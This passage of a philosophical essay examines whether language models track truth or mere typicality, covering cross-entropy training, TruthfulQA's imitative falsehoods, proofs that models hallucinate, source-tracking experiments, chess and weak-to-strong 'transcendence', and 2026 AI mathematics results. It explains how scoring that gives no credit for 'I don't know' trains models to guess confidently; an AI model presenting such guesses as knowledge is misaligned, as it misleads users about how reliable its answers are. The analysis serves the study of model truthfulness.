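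This picture also weakens two of Leighton's arguments. He called a model's memory an auxiliary store whose contents merely condition its responses. On Leibo and colleagues' account, the human hippocampus does the same job. When you learn that the capital is Canberra, the fact first influences you only when you recall it, and later becomes part of how your cortex responds. A model with saved notes would resemble a person who has just been told a fact. Leighton also said that models produce justifications without understanding them. Leibo and colleagues point to split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When the right half prompts an action, the left half, which controls speech, instantly makes up a plausible reason and states it with full confidence.

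These cases show only that people sometimes invent reasons. Another of their examples, the traditional bow makers of the Hadza in Tanzania, has a similar limit. They make excellent bows but don't know about some of the trade-offs in the design, and when researchers interviewed them, most gave explanations such as "it is the Hadza way". Custom clearly guides much of their work. But the Hadza hunt most of their meat with these bows, and a maker would presumably notice if his arrows fell short. He can be sensitive to whether a bow shoots well without knowing why it does.

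For a standard such as truth, it matters a great deal whether the convention is about which answer to give or how to find it. If everybody approved of answering "Sydney" and frowned on "Canberra", then "Sydney" would be the normative answer on this theory but still false. Leibo and colleagues reply, in effect, that communities also have conventions about how to find things out. Scientists have conventions that let observations overrule opinions. Someone who follows the convention "look it up in the official records" will answer "Canberra" even in a room full of people who say "Sydney". So pattern completion is compatible with sensitivity to evidence, as long as the pattern includes deferring to evidence.

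Observations that would count against the theory are harder to find, because any behaviour completes some pattern, as the quus example shows. The theory therefore has content only if we say in advance which pattern a person will complete. Arithmetic lets us do this. Suppose we could change all of a woman's memories of people saying that 68 + 57 is 125, so that she remembers them saying 5, and leave the rest of her mind alone. If the answer were simply a convention, she would switch to 5. If she can count and carry, she will probably work out the sum, say 125, and think that everyone else is wrong.

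Leibo and colleagues could answer that counting and carrying are also patterns with precedents, and that we should replace those too. But nobody would expect the woman to answer 125 once we had replaced every memory of how to count. So both sides make the same predictions when we replace only a few of her memories or all of them, and they differ about the cases in between. If her answer depends on the weight of precedent, nine wrong examples should outweigh one good calculation, whereas if she is following the rule, the one calculation should outweigh the nine examples. We can't edit a woman's memory like this, but we can put nine wrong examples in a model's prompt, and we can have nine strangers give a volunteer the wrong answer.

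People who break with every precedent are another hard case for the theory. Suppose a mathematician uses a method of proof that no community has approved, her colleagues mock her for it, and she turns out to be right. Her success may be explained by older conventions about what counts as a good argument. But if people like her were right far more often than chance, and no such convention could explain it, following a standard would have to involve more than precedent and sanction.

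### What each account would have us observe

| Account | What to try | What would count in the model's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kripke's community | Set sums well outside the range of its training | Its answers agree with those of competent adders |
| Sellars | Give it an unfamiliar mark scheme | It applies the scheme to others' answers and its own |
| Brandom | Refute one of its claims with real evidence | It also withdraws what it had inferred from the claim |
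| Leighton | Save two conflicting notes in its memory | It notices the conflict unprompted and resolves it |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Penalise it for false answers | It responds to the penalty as a sanction and takes more care |
| Almotahari | Break off in the middle of its reply | The user owes it an explanation |
| Hicks and colleagues | Change the evidence and keep the most familiar answer the same | Its answer changes with the evidence |
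| Leibo and colleagues | Vary the precedents and sanctions in its memory | Its answers shift as people's do |
| *Asymmetric Communication* | Nothing, since no behaviour could settle the matter | A change in human institutions |

A model can do well on one of these tests by doing badly on another. Suppose its prompt contains nine remarks that the capital of Australia is Sydney and one extract from an official gazetteer that lists Canberra. If the model answers "Sydney", it has shown the sensitivity to precedent that Leibo and colleagues describe, but it has ignored the best evidence it had. If it answers "Canberra", it may be weighing the evidence properly, or it may have seen "Canberra" too often in training for nine remarks to change its answer. To tell which, we would have to repeat the test with an invented country, whose capital the model could not have learned in training.

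## Does training on human text reward truth or typicality?

An answer is true if it fits the facts, and typical if people often write it in that context. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true, so it can favour true answers only if people mostly write them or if getting the facts right helps the model predict what people write.

### What pretraining minimises

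Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write in this way:

L(p̂) = E[−log p̂(x)], with x drawn from p

The distribution p describes how often each piece of text occurs in the training data, p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to the text x, and E is an average over the data. The −log of a probability is near 0 when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, so the loss is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote.

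Suppose 70 per cent of the relevant texts name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 30 per cent name Sydney. If the model gives "Canberra" probability q and "Sydney" probability 1 − q, its average loss on that word is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

| Probability given to "Canberra" | Average loss (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

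The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7. A model that gave the true answer a probability near 1 would have a higher average loss than one that matched the writers' frequencies, because its loss would be large each time the answer in a text was "Sydney". The same holds for any number of possible answers. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the text, which the model can't change, plus a measure of the mismatch between p̂ and p that is zero only when p̂ = p.

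The model's answer also depends on how the developer has the software choose a word from these probabilities. If the software samples at random according to the probabilities, the model answers "Canberra" 70 per cent of the time. If it always takes the most likely word, the model answers "Canberra" every time, and the minority's mistake disappears. But if 60 per cent of texts on some other subject share an error, sampling gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time, while always taking the most likely word gives the wrong answer every time.

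### Popular misconceptions

An imitative falsehood is a false answer that a model gives because it is common in the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term and contrasts these falsehoods with ordinary failures to learn. Asked for 1,241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. People don't often write 14,812 as the answer to that problem, so a model that learned its training text better should stop making this mistake. GPT-3 also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. People often write that, so learning the text better should make the mistake more likely.

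To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that they expected some people to get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried the first batch on the largest version of GPT-3 and threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted.

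The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. With the standard prompt, the smallest GPT-3 was truthful 37 per cent of the time and the largest 20 per cent. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

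This example also suggests that the small models did well partly because their answers often didn't address the question. The smallest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 14 per cent of the time, and the largest did so 18 per cent of the time. The larger model therefore gave no fewer informative true answers, but it gave false answers in many cases where the smaller one gave empty ones. Evasion can't be the whole explanation, though, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't evade.

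Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models did better on these questions, which had the same form but no popular wrong answer. Rewording the original questions made little difference. Both results are consistent with the models repeating misconceptions rather than being confused by odd phrasing.

The pattern did not last long. Lin and colleagues later added results for several newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. These models did better, and among the largest sizes, larger models again scored higher, although still well below humans. Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if it had been asked to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, the old pattern returned, which suggests that plain imitation caused it.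 In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported that later stages of training reduce common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The 2021 scores are therefore poor evidence about current chatbots. High scores on the same questions now would also be hard to interpret, because the questions and answers have been public for years and a model may have learned them.

### Mistakes from a text without mistakes

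Correcting every falsehood in the training text would still leave a model that makes things up. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, producing valid statements and recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of statements from an error-free training text and half of plausible errors picked at random. The task is to say which statements are valid. Any language model can take this test if we count it as accepting a statement whenever it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They show that

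err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of the "is it valid?" test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, compares how often the training text and the model's own output fall among the statements it accepts. It is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise the algorithm could lower the loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

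If a model misclassifies 10 per cent of the statements on the test, at least about 20 per cent of what it produces will be wrong. Roughly, this is because a model that can't distinguish errors from facts assigns some probability to errors, and will sometimes produce them.

Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but an ordinary person's may appear only in an obituary. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gave a lower limit on how often a model can be expected to invent such facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

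Counting the facts that appear only once in the training text lets us estimate roughly how many questions will concern facts that never appeared. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. Turing's method gives an estimated 20 per cent chance that the next bird will belong to a species she hasn't recorded.

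A typical answer to a question about someone's birthday is a date, so the model produces a date. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in the autumn. As with the card player's jack of hearts, a correct answer would have been pure outcome luck.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models don't inevitably make things up. A program could answer some questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never make anything up, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

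Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests are training them to guess, and some of the models' correct answers on those tests are lucky guesses.

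They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from guessing, so it should say that it doesn't know. Unlike the ordinary scheme, this one rewards a model for responding to how good its grounds are.

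### Learning who tends to be right

Training with cross-entropy also rewards a model for using anything in the context that helps prediction. Kalai and colleagues discuss an old kind of model that predicted each word from only the previous two. In "She lost it and was completely out of", the last two words, "out of", fit both "her mind" and "his mind", so a model that keeps track of the subject predicts better.

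A model can also answer more accurately by keeping track of who is writing. Suppose that two-fifths of texts about Australia's capital come from careful reference works, which say "Canberra" 99 per cent of the time, and the rest come from people who are right half the time. Overall, about 70 per cent of the texts say "Canberra". But a model that recognises the style of a reference work can give "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 in those texts. If developers then train it to answer as reference works do, it will be right far more often than the average text.

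*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that language models group together sources that are usually right. No source is right about everything, but these sources may share features such as a formal style. A model could learn to represent them as a single "persona" and write as they would, even on subjects where it had little other guidance.

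Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Alpaca, on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The test questions concerned different facts, so the fine-tuning couldn't simply have supplied the answers. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 10 per cent. When the researchers judged the answers themselves, the scores were lower but followed the same pattern. Training on two sets of ordinary questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. They also found that a simple classifier could partly predict from the network's internal state, before the model answered, whether its answer would be truthful.

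The gain may be partly due to how the questions were written. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many of them contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve by disagreeing more often. On a separate collection of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error, although fine-tuning on false ones reduced it to 31. The experiment is stronger evidence that a little training can shift a model's answers on many subjects at once than that the shift is towards truth itself.

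They then generated artificial text in which imaginary sources wrote equations using made-up operators, each with two possible meanings. For example, 3 and 2 might make 5 under an operator's "true" meaning (addition) and 1 under its "false" one (subtraction). In one version, some sources used the true meanings of nearly all the operators and others nearly always used the false ones. In another, each source was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. A small network trained on the first version could extend a new source's truthfulness to operators it hadn't seen that source use. A network trained on the second behaved much more erratically.

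Joshi and colleagues picked the "true" meaning of each operator at random. From the equations, the network could learn which sources went together but not which meanings were true, and it could have learned just as much if they had swapped the labels. In real text, too, conspiracy theorists may resemble one another as much as careful reporters do. A model that has learned to distinguish the two groups still needs something to make it answer like the reporters. In the Alpaca experiment, people who knew the answers supplied that guidance.

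A model might also learn more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in two stages in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. In the first stage, they gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on questions and answers about them, such as what "xyz" did for a living. They also included statements of who each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two random strings of letters that served as the names of two sources. If a statement from the good source identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" were true of Cleopatra, whereas statements from the bad source did not match the answers.

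In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new aliases from both sources, with no questions or answers. Both sources were now accurate. The model later answered questions about the new people better when the good source had introduced them. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models and when the good source had been more consistently right. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for trusting one source more, so it must have acquired that tendency in the first stage.

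This is closer to the tracker than to the copier, because the copier would count both sources equally. But when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did even better on statements from a third source it had never seen, and they couldn't explain why. Reliability in this experiment also meant agreeing with the rest of the training text. If nearly everybody believed that Sydney was the capital, a source that said so would help the model predict what other people wrote, so it would count as reliable. The model would have learned to rely on sources that are useful for prediction, which are often, but not always, accurate.

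### Ratings and checked answers

After pretraining, developers can reward answers for something other than being likely continuations, such as being correct. If most of the training text wrongly said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, pretraining would favour "Sydney", while rewarding correct answers would favour "Canberra".

| Stage | What raises an answer's score | Which answer it favours |
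|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Matching what people wrote | Sydney, in proportion to how often they wrote it |
| Human ratings | Pleasing the raters | Whichever the raters believe, or Canberra if they look it up |
| Automatic check | Matching an answer key | Canberra, if the key is right |

Human ratings favour truth only as far as raters can recognise it and care about it more than other things. When a model is asked for someone's birthday, a rater who can't check the answer may well prefer a reply that gives an exact date to one that admits ignorance. She may also prefer a reply that agrees with her. But raters are often more accurate than the average text about familiar misconceptions, which helps to explain why training on ratings has made these less common in models' replies.

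An automatic check doesn't depend on what a rater finds pleasing. But if it covers only the final answer, a solution that reaches it through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a good one, so this training can reinforce outcome luck. Over many problems, though, guessing is rewarded less often than careful calculation. On four-option questions, guessing is right 25 per cent of the time, while careful calculation might be right 90 per cent of the time. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, a blind guess is almost never right.

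Checks can also reward a method that finds answers nobody has written down. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, went through the word letter by letter and counted one D. It could do this without having read how many Ds the word contains.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

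Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checked answers gives a model new abilities or makes better use of those it already has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the second view. It found that the base model could already produce the lines of reasoning that models used after this training. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank during training, and six popular reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. In contrast, distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, could widen a model's abilities by adding new patterns of reasoning.

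Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2 per cent of its attempts. Given 100 attempts at either problem, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once. After training, the model solves the first problem in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate has risen from 2 to 45 per cent, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

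*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base model if it follows a curriculum, which usually means moving from easier problems to harder ones. A curriculum might help by making correct answers common enough to reward. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts, so a program that checks only the final answer will rarely reward it. But if training on shorter problems first raises the model's success rate at each step to 95 per cent, it will get all ten right about 60 per cent of the time.

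Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how rarely the base model can succeed and still be said to have the ability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* observes that language models commonly give every possible string of text a probability above zero. They could therefore, in principle, produce every false statement and every correct proof. So it means little to say that the base model could already have produced an answer unless we also say how often. An answer it gives once in 1,000 attempts and an answer it gives once in a trillion are both possible, but only the first would turn up in an ordinary experiment.

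Sharpening reasoning that a model can already produce may matter as much for epistemic credit as creating new reasoning. When a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, its success looks lucky, because it could easily have given one of its usual wrong answers. If training makes the same line of reasoning succeed 90 per cent of the time, we have much better grounds for attributing the success to competence, even if the base model could have written every step.

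### What is a trained mechanism for?

Training on checked answers strengthens some tendencies because they led to correct answers, much as natural selection preserves a trait because of what it does. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that this kind of selection can turn mere agreement with a rule into something purposive. A heart pumps blood and also makes a sound, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's proper function, the effect for which selection favoured it.

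Millikan's main example is the male hoverfly, which turns to intercept passing females rather than flying straight at them. The size of his turn is the angle of the female's image on his retina, minus a tenth of the speed at which the image is moving, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, he turns 130 degrees. Presumably he does no arithmetic. He has inherited a mechanism that makes him conform to this rule, and males have it because it helped their ancestors catch females. Millikan says that he has an unexpressed purpose to conform to the rule. If the wind blows him round to the correct angle, he coincides with the rule but shows no competence in following it.

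This gives Millikan an answer to Kripke's sceptic. Suppose no male hoverfly had ever met a female whose image moved clockwise at 500 to 510 degrees per second. All past successes would then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, under which the male turns as usual except at those speeds, when he does nothing. But the exception never helped his ancestors, so it is not part of the mechanism's purpose. Millikan compares this to her coat, which keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red.

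The network that learned from sums of numbers below 57 is in a similar position. If training strengthened a mechanism because the sums came out right, then the limit of 57 played no part in its success. The mechanism is for adding, and answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be a mistake even if the network was disposed to give that answer. A sceptic could reply that this assumes addition is the simple rule and quus the complicated one. Millikan admits that she relies on such an assumption and says that defending it is not her task.

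Networks don't have ancestors, but Millikan also allows for purposes that come from learning. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will learn to avoid the taste. Avoiding soap becomes one of the rat's purposes, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before, because it inherited a mechanism for learning to avoid poison. Engineers designed the network's way of learning, so the network didn't inherit it from ancestors that survived because of it. We could still extend Millikan's account to networks, either by counting training as a kind of selection or by tracing networks' purposes back to their engineers' purposes.

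On either version, what training rewarded matters. Pretraining strengthened whatever helped predict the text, including its mistakes, so the mechanism was not selected for truth. Truth might still have been a means to good prediction, as the hoverfly's turn is a means to catching a female. If the only good way to predict gazetteers is to match each country with its capital, part of the network may have the function of making that match. But that function serves prediction, and where writers are usually wrong, predicting their text well requires repeating their mistake.

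Training on checked answers comes closer to rewarding truth. But if 2 of every 100 answers in the key are wrong, training rewards the model for matching those as much as for matching the other 98. A male hoverfly, by contrast, gains nothing when he chases a pebble, so Millikan can say that his mechanism is for catching females and not for chasing small moving objects. The model's mechanism is, strictly, for matching the key. We can say that it is for giving true answers if developers also correct bad keys and abandon models that mislead their users, because truth then helps to explain which mechanisms survive.

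Millikan thinks that human speech has a purpose of this kind. A sincere speaker aims to say "It is snowing in Atlanta" only when it is snowing there, and follows more immediate rules about evidence to do so. People can achieve the same aim by different means. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, could not have used the same evidence as most English speakers, but she still spoke English. If Millikan is right, a model that has only ever received text could also have the purpose of saying what is true.

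### Selected for correctness, without grasping it

A natural objection is that none of this requires the model to grasp what makes an answer correct. If being selected for correct answers were enough for that, any mechanism selected for a function would understand that function, yet hearts don't understand circulation.

Millikan has a partial reply. She points out that Kripke seems to want something before the mind that justifies each step in following a rule, and she doesn't try to supply it. Any instruction we hold in mind would need a further rule for interpreting it, so explicit intentions must ultimately rest on unexpressed purposes. This is a good reason to think that human understanding depends on such purposes, but it doesn't show that anything with such a purpose understands. A person who adds can also explain carrying, spot someone else's mistake and say why it is wrong, while a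 hoverfly can do nothing comparable.

Her account also makes purpose depend on history, but credit for correct answers doesn't seem to depend on it. Two networks could have exactly the same weights, one through training on checked sums and the other through an accident with a random number generator. On Millikan's view, only the first has the purpose of adding. But the same calculations explain why both get their sums right, and we could trust them equally with new ones. The second network was extremely lucky to have the ability, but this is only capacity luck.

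The hoverfly also shows why having the right function isn't enough for norm-sensitivity. His rule works because females are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second. If they slowed to half that speed, he would go on making the same turns and miss them. He would still have the purpose of catching females, but he couldn't adjust his method. A model trained on checked sums could be just as rigid. If it had acquired only a well-rewarded habit, it would still answer 12 instead of 14 after someone explained base eight and asked for 7 + 5 in that notation.

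## Can a model be right where the people it learned from were wrong?

If a model gives a correct answer that none of the people it learned from gave, it can't have copied that answer whole, so something else must explain why it is right. But a model can have a better record than any of those people without giving any new answers. Suppose three people answer the same 90 questions about capitals. The first gets all 30 questions about Asia wrong, the second all 30 about Africa, and the third all 30 about Europe. Each gets the other 60 right. Two of the three are right on every question, so a model that just counts answers and gives the most common one gets all 90 right.

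So even if a model has a better record than anyone whose writing it was trained on, we need to know how it did better before we can conclude that it does more than copy.

### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on chess games from the website Lichess. They use "transcendence" for cases where a model does better on average than the best of the people who produced its training data. Their models learned to predict the next character in text that contained only moves and results, with no rules or pictures of the board. One model learned from players rated no higher than 1,000, another from players up to 1,300, and a third from players up to 1,500. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its easier levels. The first two models both played at a rating of about 1,500.

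They did this only at a temperature near 0, where the software almost always picks the most likely move. At temperature 1, it samples moves according to the model's probabilities.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting a model can't transcend at temperature 1. Suppose the data come equally from k players who face the same positions, and R(i) is the average score of player i's moves. A model that has learned their moves perfectly will in effect pick one of the players at random each time, so its average score is

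R(model) = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(k)] / k

An average can't be higher than its highest member. At a temperature near 0, the model instead makes the move that most players would make. Weak players often play sensibly for a while and then blunder, but they blunder in different ways, so the sensible move is usually the most common one.

Their measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, as estimated with Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model seems to have improved mostly by avoiding blunders at critical moments.

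The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1,000 player plays like a 1,500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500 player doesn't play like a 2,000 player who makes them. The stronger players' moves were also less varied, which supports this, although the researchers could measure variety only in common positions. If none of the players knows how to win an endgame, voting won't produce the method. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

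### What a vote can correct

Suppose eleven judges vote on a yes-or-no question, each has probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has probability

P = Σ C(11, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 11

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
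|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 25% | 2% |

A majority vote is more accurate than a single judge if the judges are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong. Adding judges strengthens both effects. If most people believe that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, a model that follows the majority will be wrong more often than the people it learned from. The benefit of voting also depends on the judges making their errors somewhat independently. If all eleven judges took their answers from the same guidebook, they would be right or wrong together, and the majority would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

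The results for judges who are usually wrong apply only when there are two possible answers. When there are many, the right one can win with a small share of the vote if the wrong votes are scattered. For example, in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up thousands of facts about fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew some of them and were wrong about the rest. They trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly. About 20 experts gave the right answer to each question, while the other 80 disagreed with one another.

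### Three ways to do better than one's sources

Abreu and colleagues call this first way of outperforming one's sources "skill denoising." It doesn't require sensitivity to truth or evidence, because the copier does it too.

The second, skill selection, relies on people writing more about what they know. Suppose lawyers are right about law 90 per cent of the time and about cryptography 30 per cent of the time, and cryptographers are the reverse. Each group is then right 60 per cent of the time on average across the two subjects. If lawyers write 80 per cent of the texts about law, a model that samples from those texts will be right about law 78 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78). If cryptographers write 80 per cent of the texts about cryptography, the model will do equally well there. If both groups wrote equally about both subjects, it would be right only 60 per cent of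 the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that, with two experts, a model can beat both in this way only if each tends to write more where they are more accurate. In their experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects.

In these experiments, the experts kept quiet about what they didn't know, so most of the texts on each subject would come from people who knew it. That would help the copier, which counts texts, as well as the tracker, which weighs evidence by its quality. To show that a model is sensitive to evidence, we would need a case where the experts are outnumbered on their own subject and the model follows them anyway.

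The third way, skill generalisation, means answering a question that none of the experts could answer. If one expert knows which town a singer was born in, and another knows who founded that town, neither can say who founded the singer's birthplace, but a model trained on both might. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, LLaMA 3.2, which has a billion weights. It had learned nearly all the single facts, but it combined facts from different experts correctly only 34 per cent of the time. Simple shortcuts, such as giving the most common answer of the right type, would have scored 20 per cent. When the researchers had the model write out the intermediate step, such as the town's name, it scored over 60 per cent.

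Of the three, only generalisation would be good evidence that a model is sensitive to a standard, which here would be validity. The copier can't find the answer in its text by counting, because nobody wrote it. The answer is correct because it follows from two other facts, so a model sensitive to validity should change its answer if we change either fact. A score of 34 per cent suggests that this small model sometimes combined the facts but often relied on something else.

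### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers sometimes want a model to do better than whoever labels its training examples. To study this, researchers have a weak model label the examples and then train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. When the stronger model is more accurate than the weak one, they call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) presents the idea that the stronger model already understands the task and only needs the labels to bring that understanding out. The stronger model should therefore disagree with the labels where they are wrong. Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 statements about capitals as true or false and gets 100 wrong, including "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which it labels true. A stronger model that learned geography in pretraining and is then trained on these labels may find that "mark the true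 statements" fits them better than any other simple rule. It might then label the statement about Sydney false.

Later work has tried to establish when this will happen. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least the amount that they disagree:

error(student) ≤ error(teacher) − disagreement(student, teacher)

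If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This bound can't hold in general, because a student that answered at random would also disagree with its teacher often. The analysis also found that a poor teacher limits how good the student can become, and that training the student for too long makes it learn the teacher's mistakes.

The student's correct answer about Sydney can't have come from its teacher, which taught the opposite. But the student could have learned it from human-written text during pretraining. If most of that text had also been wrong, the student might have disagreed with its teacher only by repeating a popular misconception. Its answer therefore shows some independence from its teacher, but not from human writers in general.

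### Mathematics in late 2026

Open problems in mathematics provide a better test, because the training text should contain no solution to copy. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The model had found existing papers that Bloom didn't know about.

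Models have since solved problems that were open, as far as anyone knows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures from Bloom's website for their interest and difficulty. Each solution must be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3 per cent). By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

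In that release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them. The company claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean.

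Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2 per cent of the total, which must be a minimum because nobody could have read 722 manuscripts closely in a few days. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which make up more than half of the total.

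A proof in Lean can also mislead, because Lean checks only that the argument proves the formal statement it was given. If someone translated the problem wrongly, the proof may be valid but solve a different problem. For the Erdős test, Bloom reviewed the statements Epoch had newly translated, and the others came from a public library. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in that release matched the original problems.

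Independent checks on the most famous results had gone further by the end of November.

| Result | What people outside the company confirmed | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations, a case of the problem (OpenAI, September) | A Cambridge team thinks the Lean code reflects a solution | The code doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI, October) | Five physicists whom OpenAI convened found that the Lean statement matched the problem | They did not claim to understand the full written proof |
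| Riemann hypothesis (an Anthropic mathematician with Claude, November) | Two organisations that support Lean and its main library certified both statement and proof | No human fully understood the proof, and the certificate didn't cover the more general version |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes the Cambridge team's finding, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports the physicists' verdict. The Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859. Its proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the groups ran it through several independent checking programs so that a fault in one wouldn't matter. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have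 finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team later cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct.

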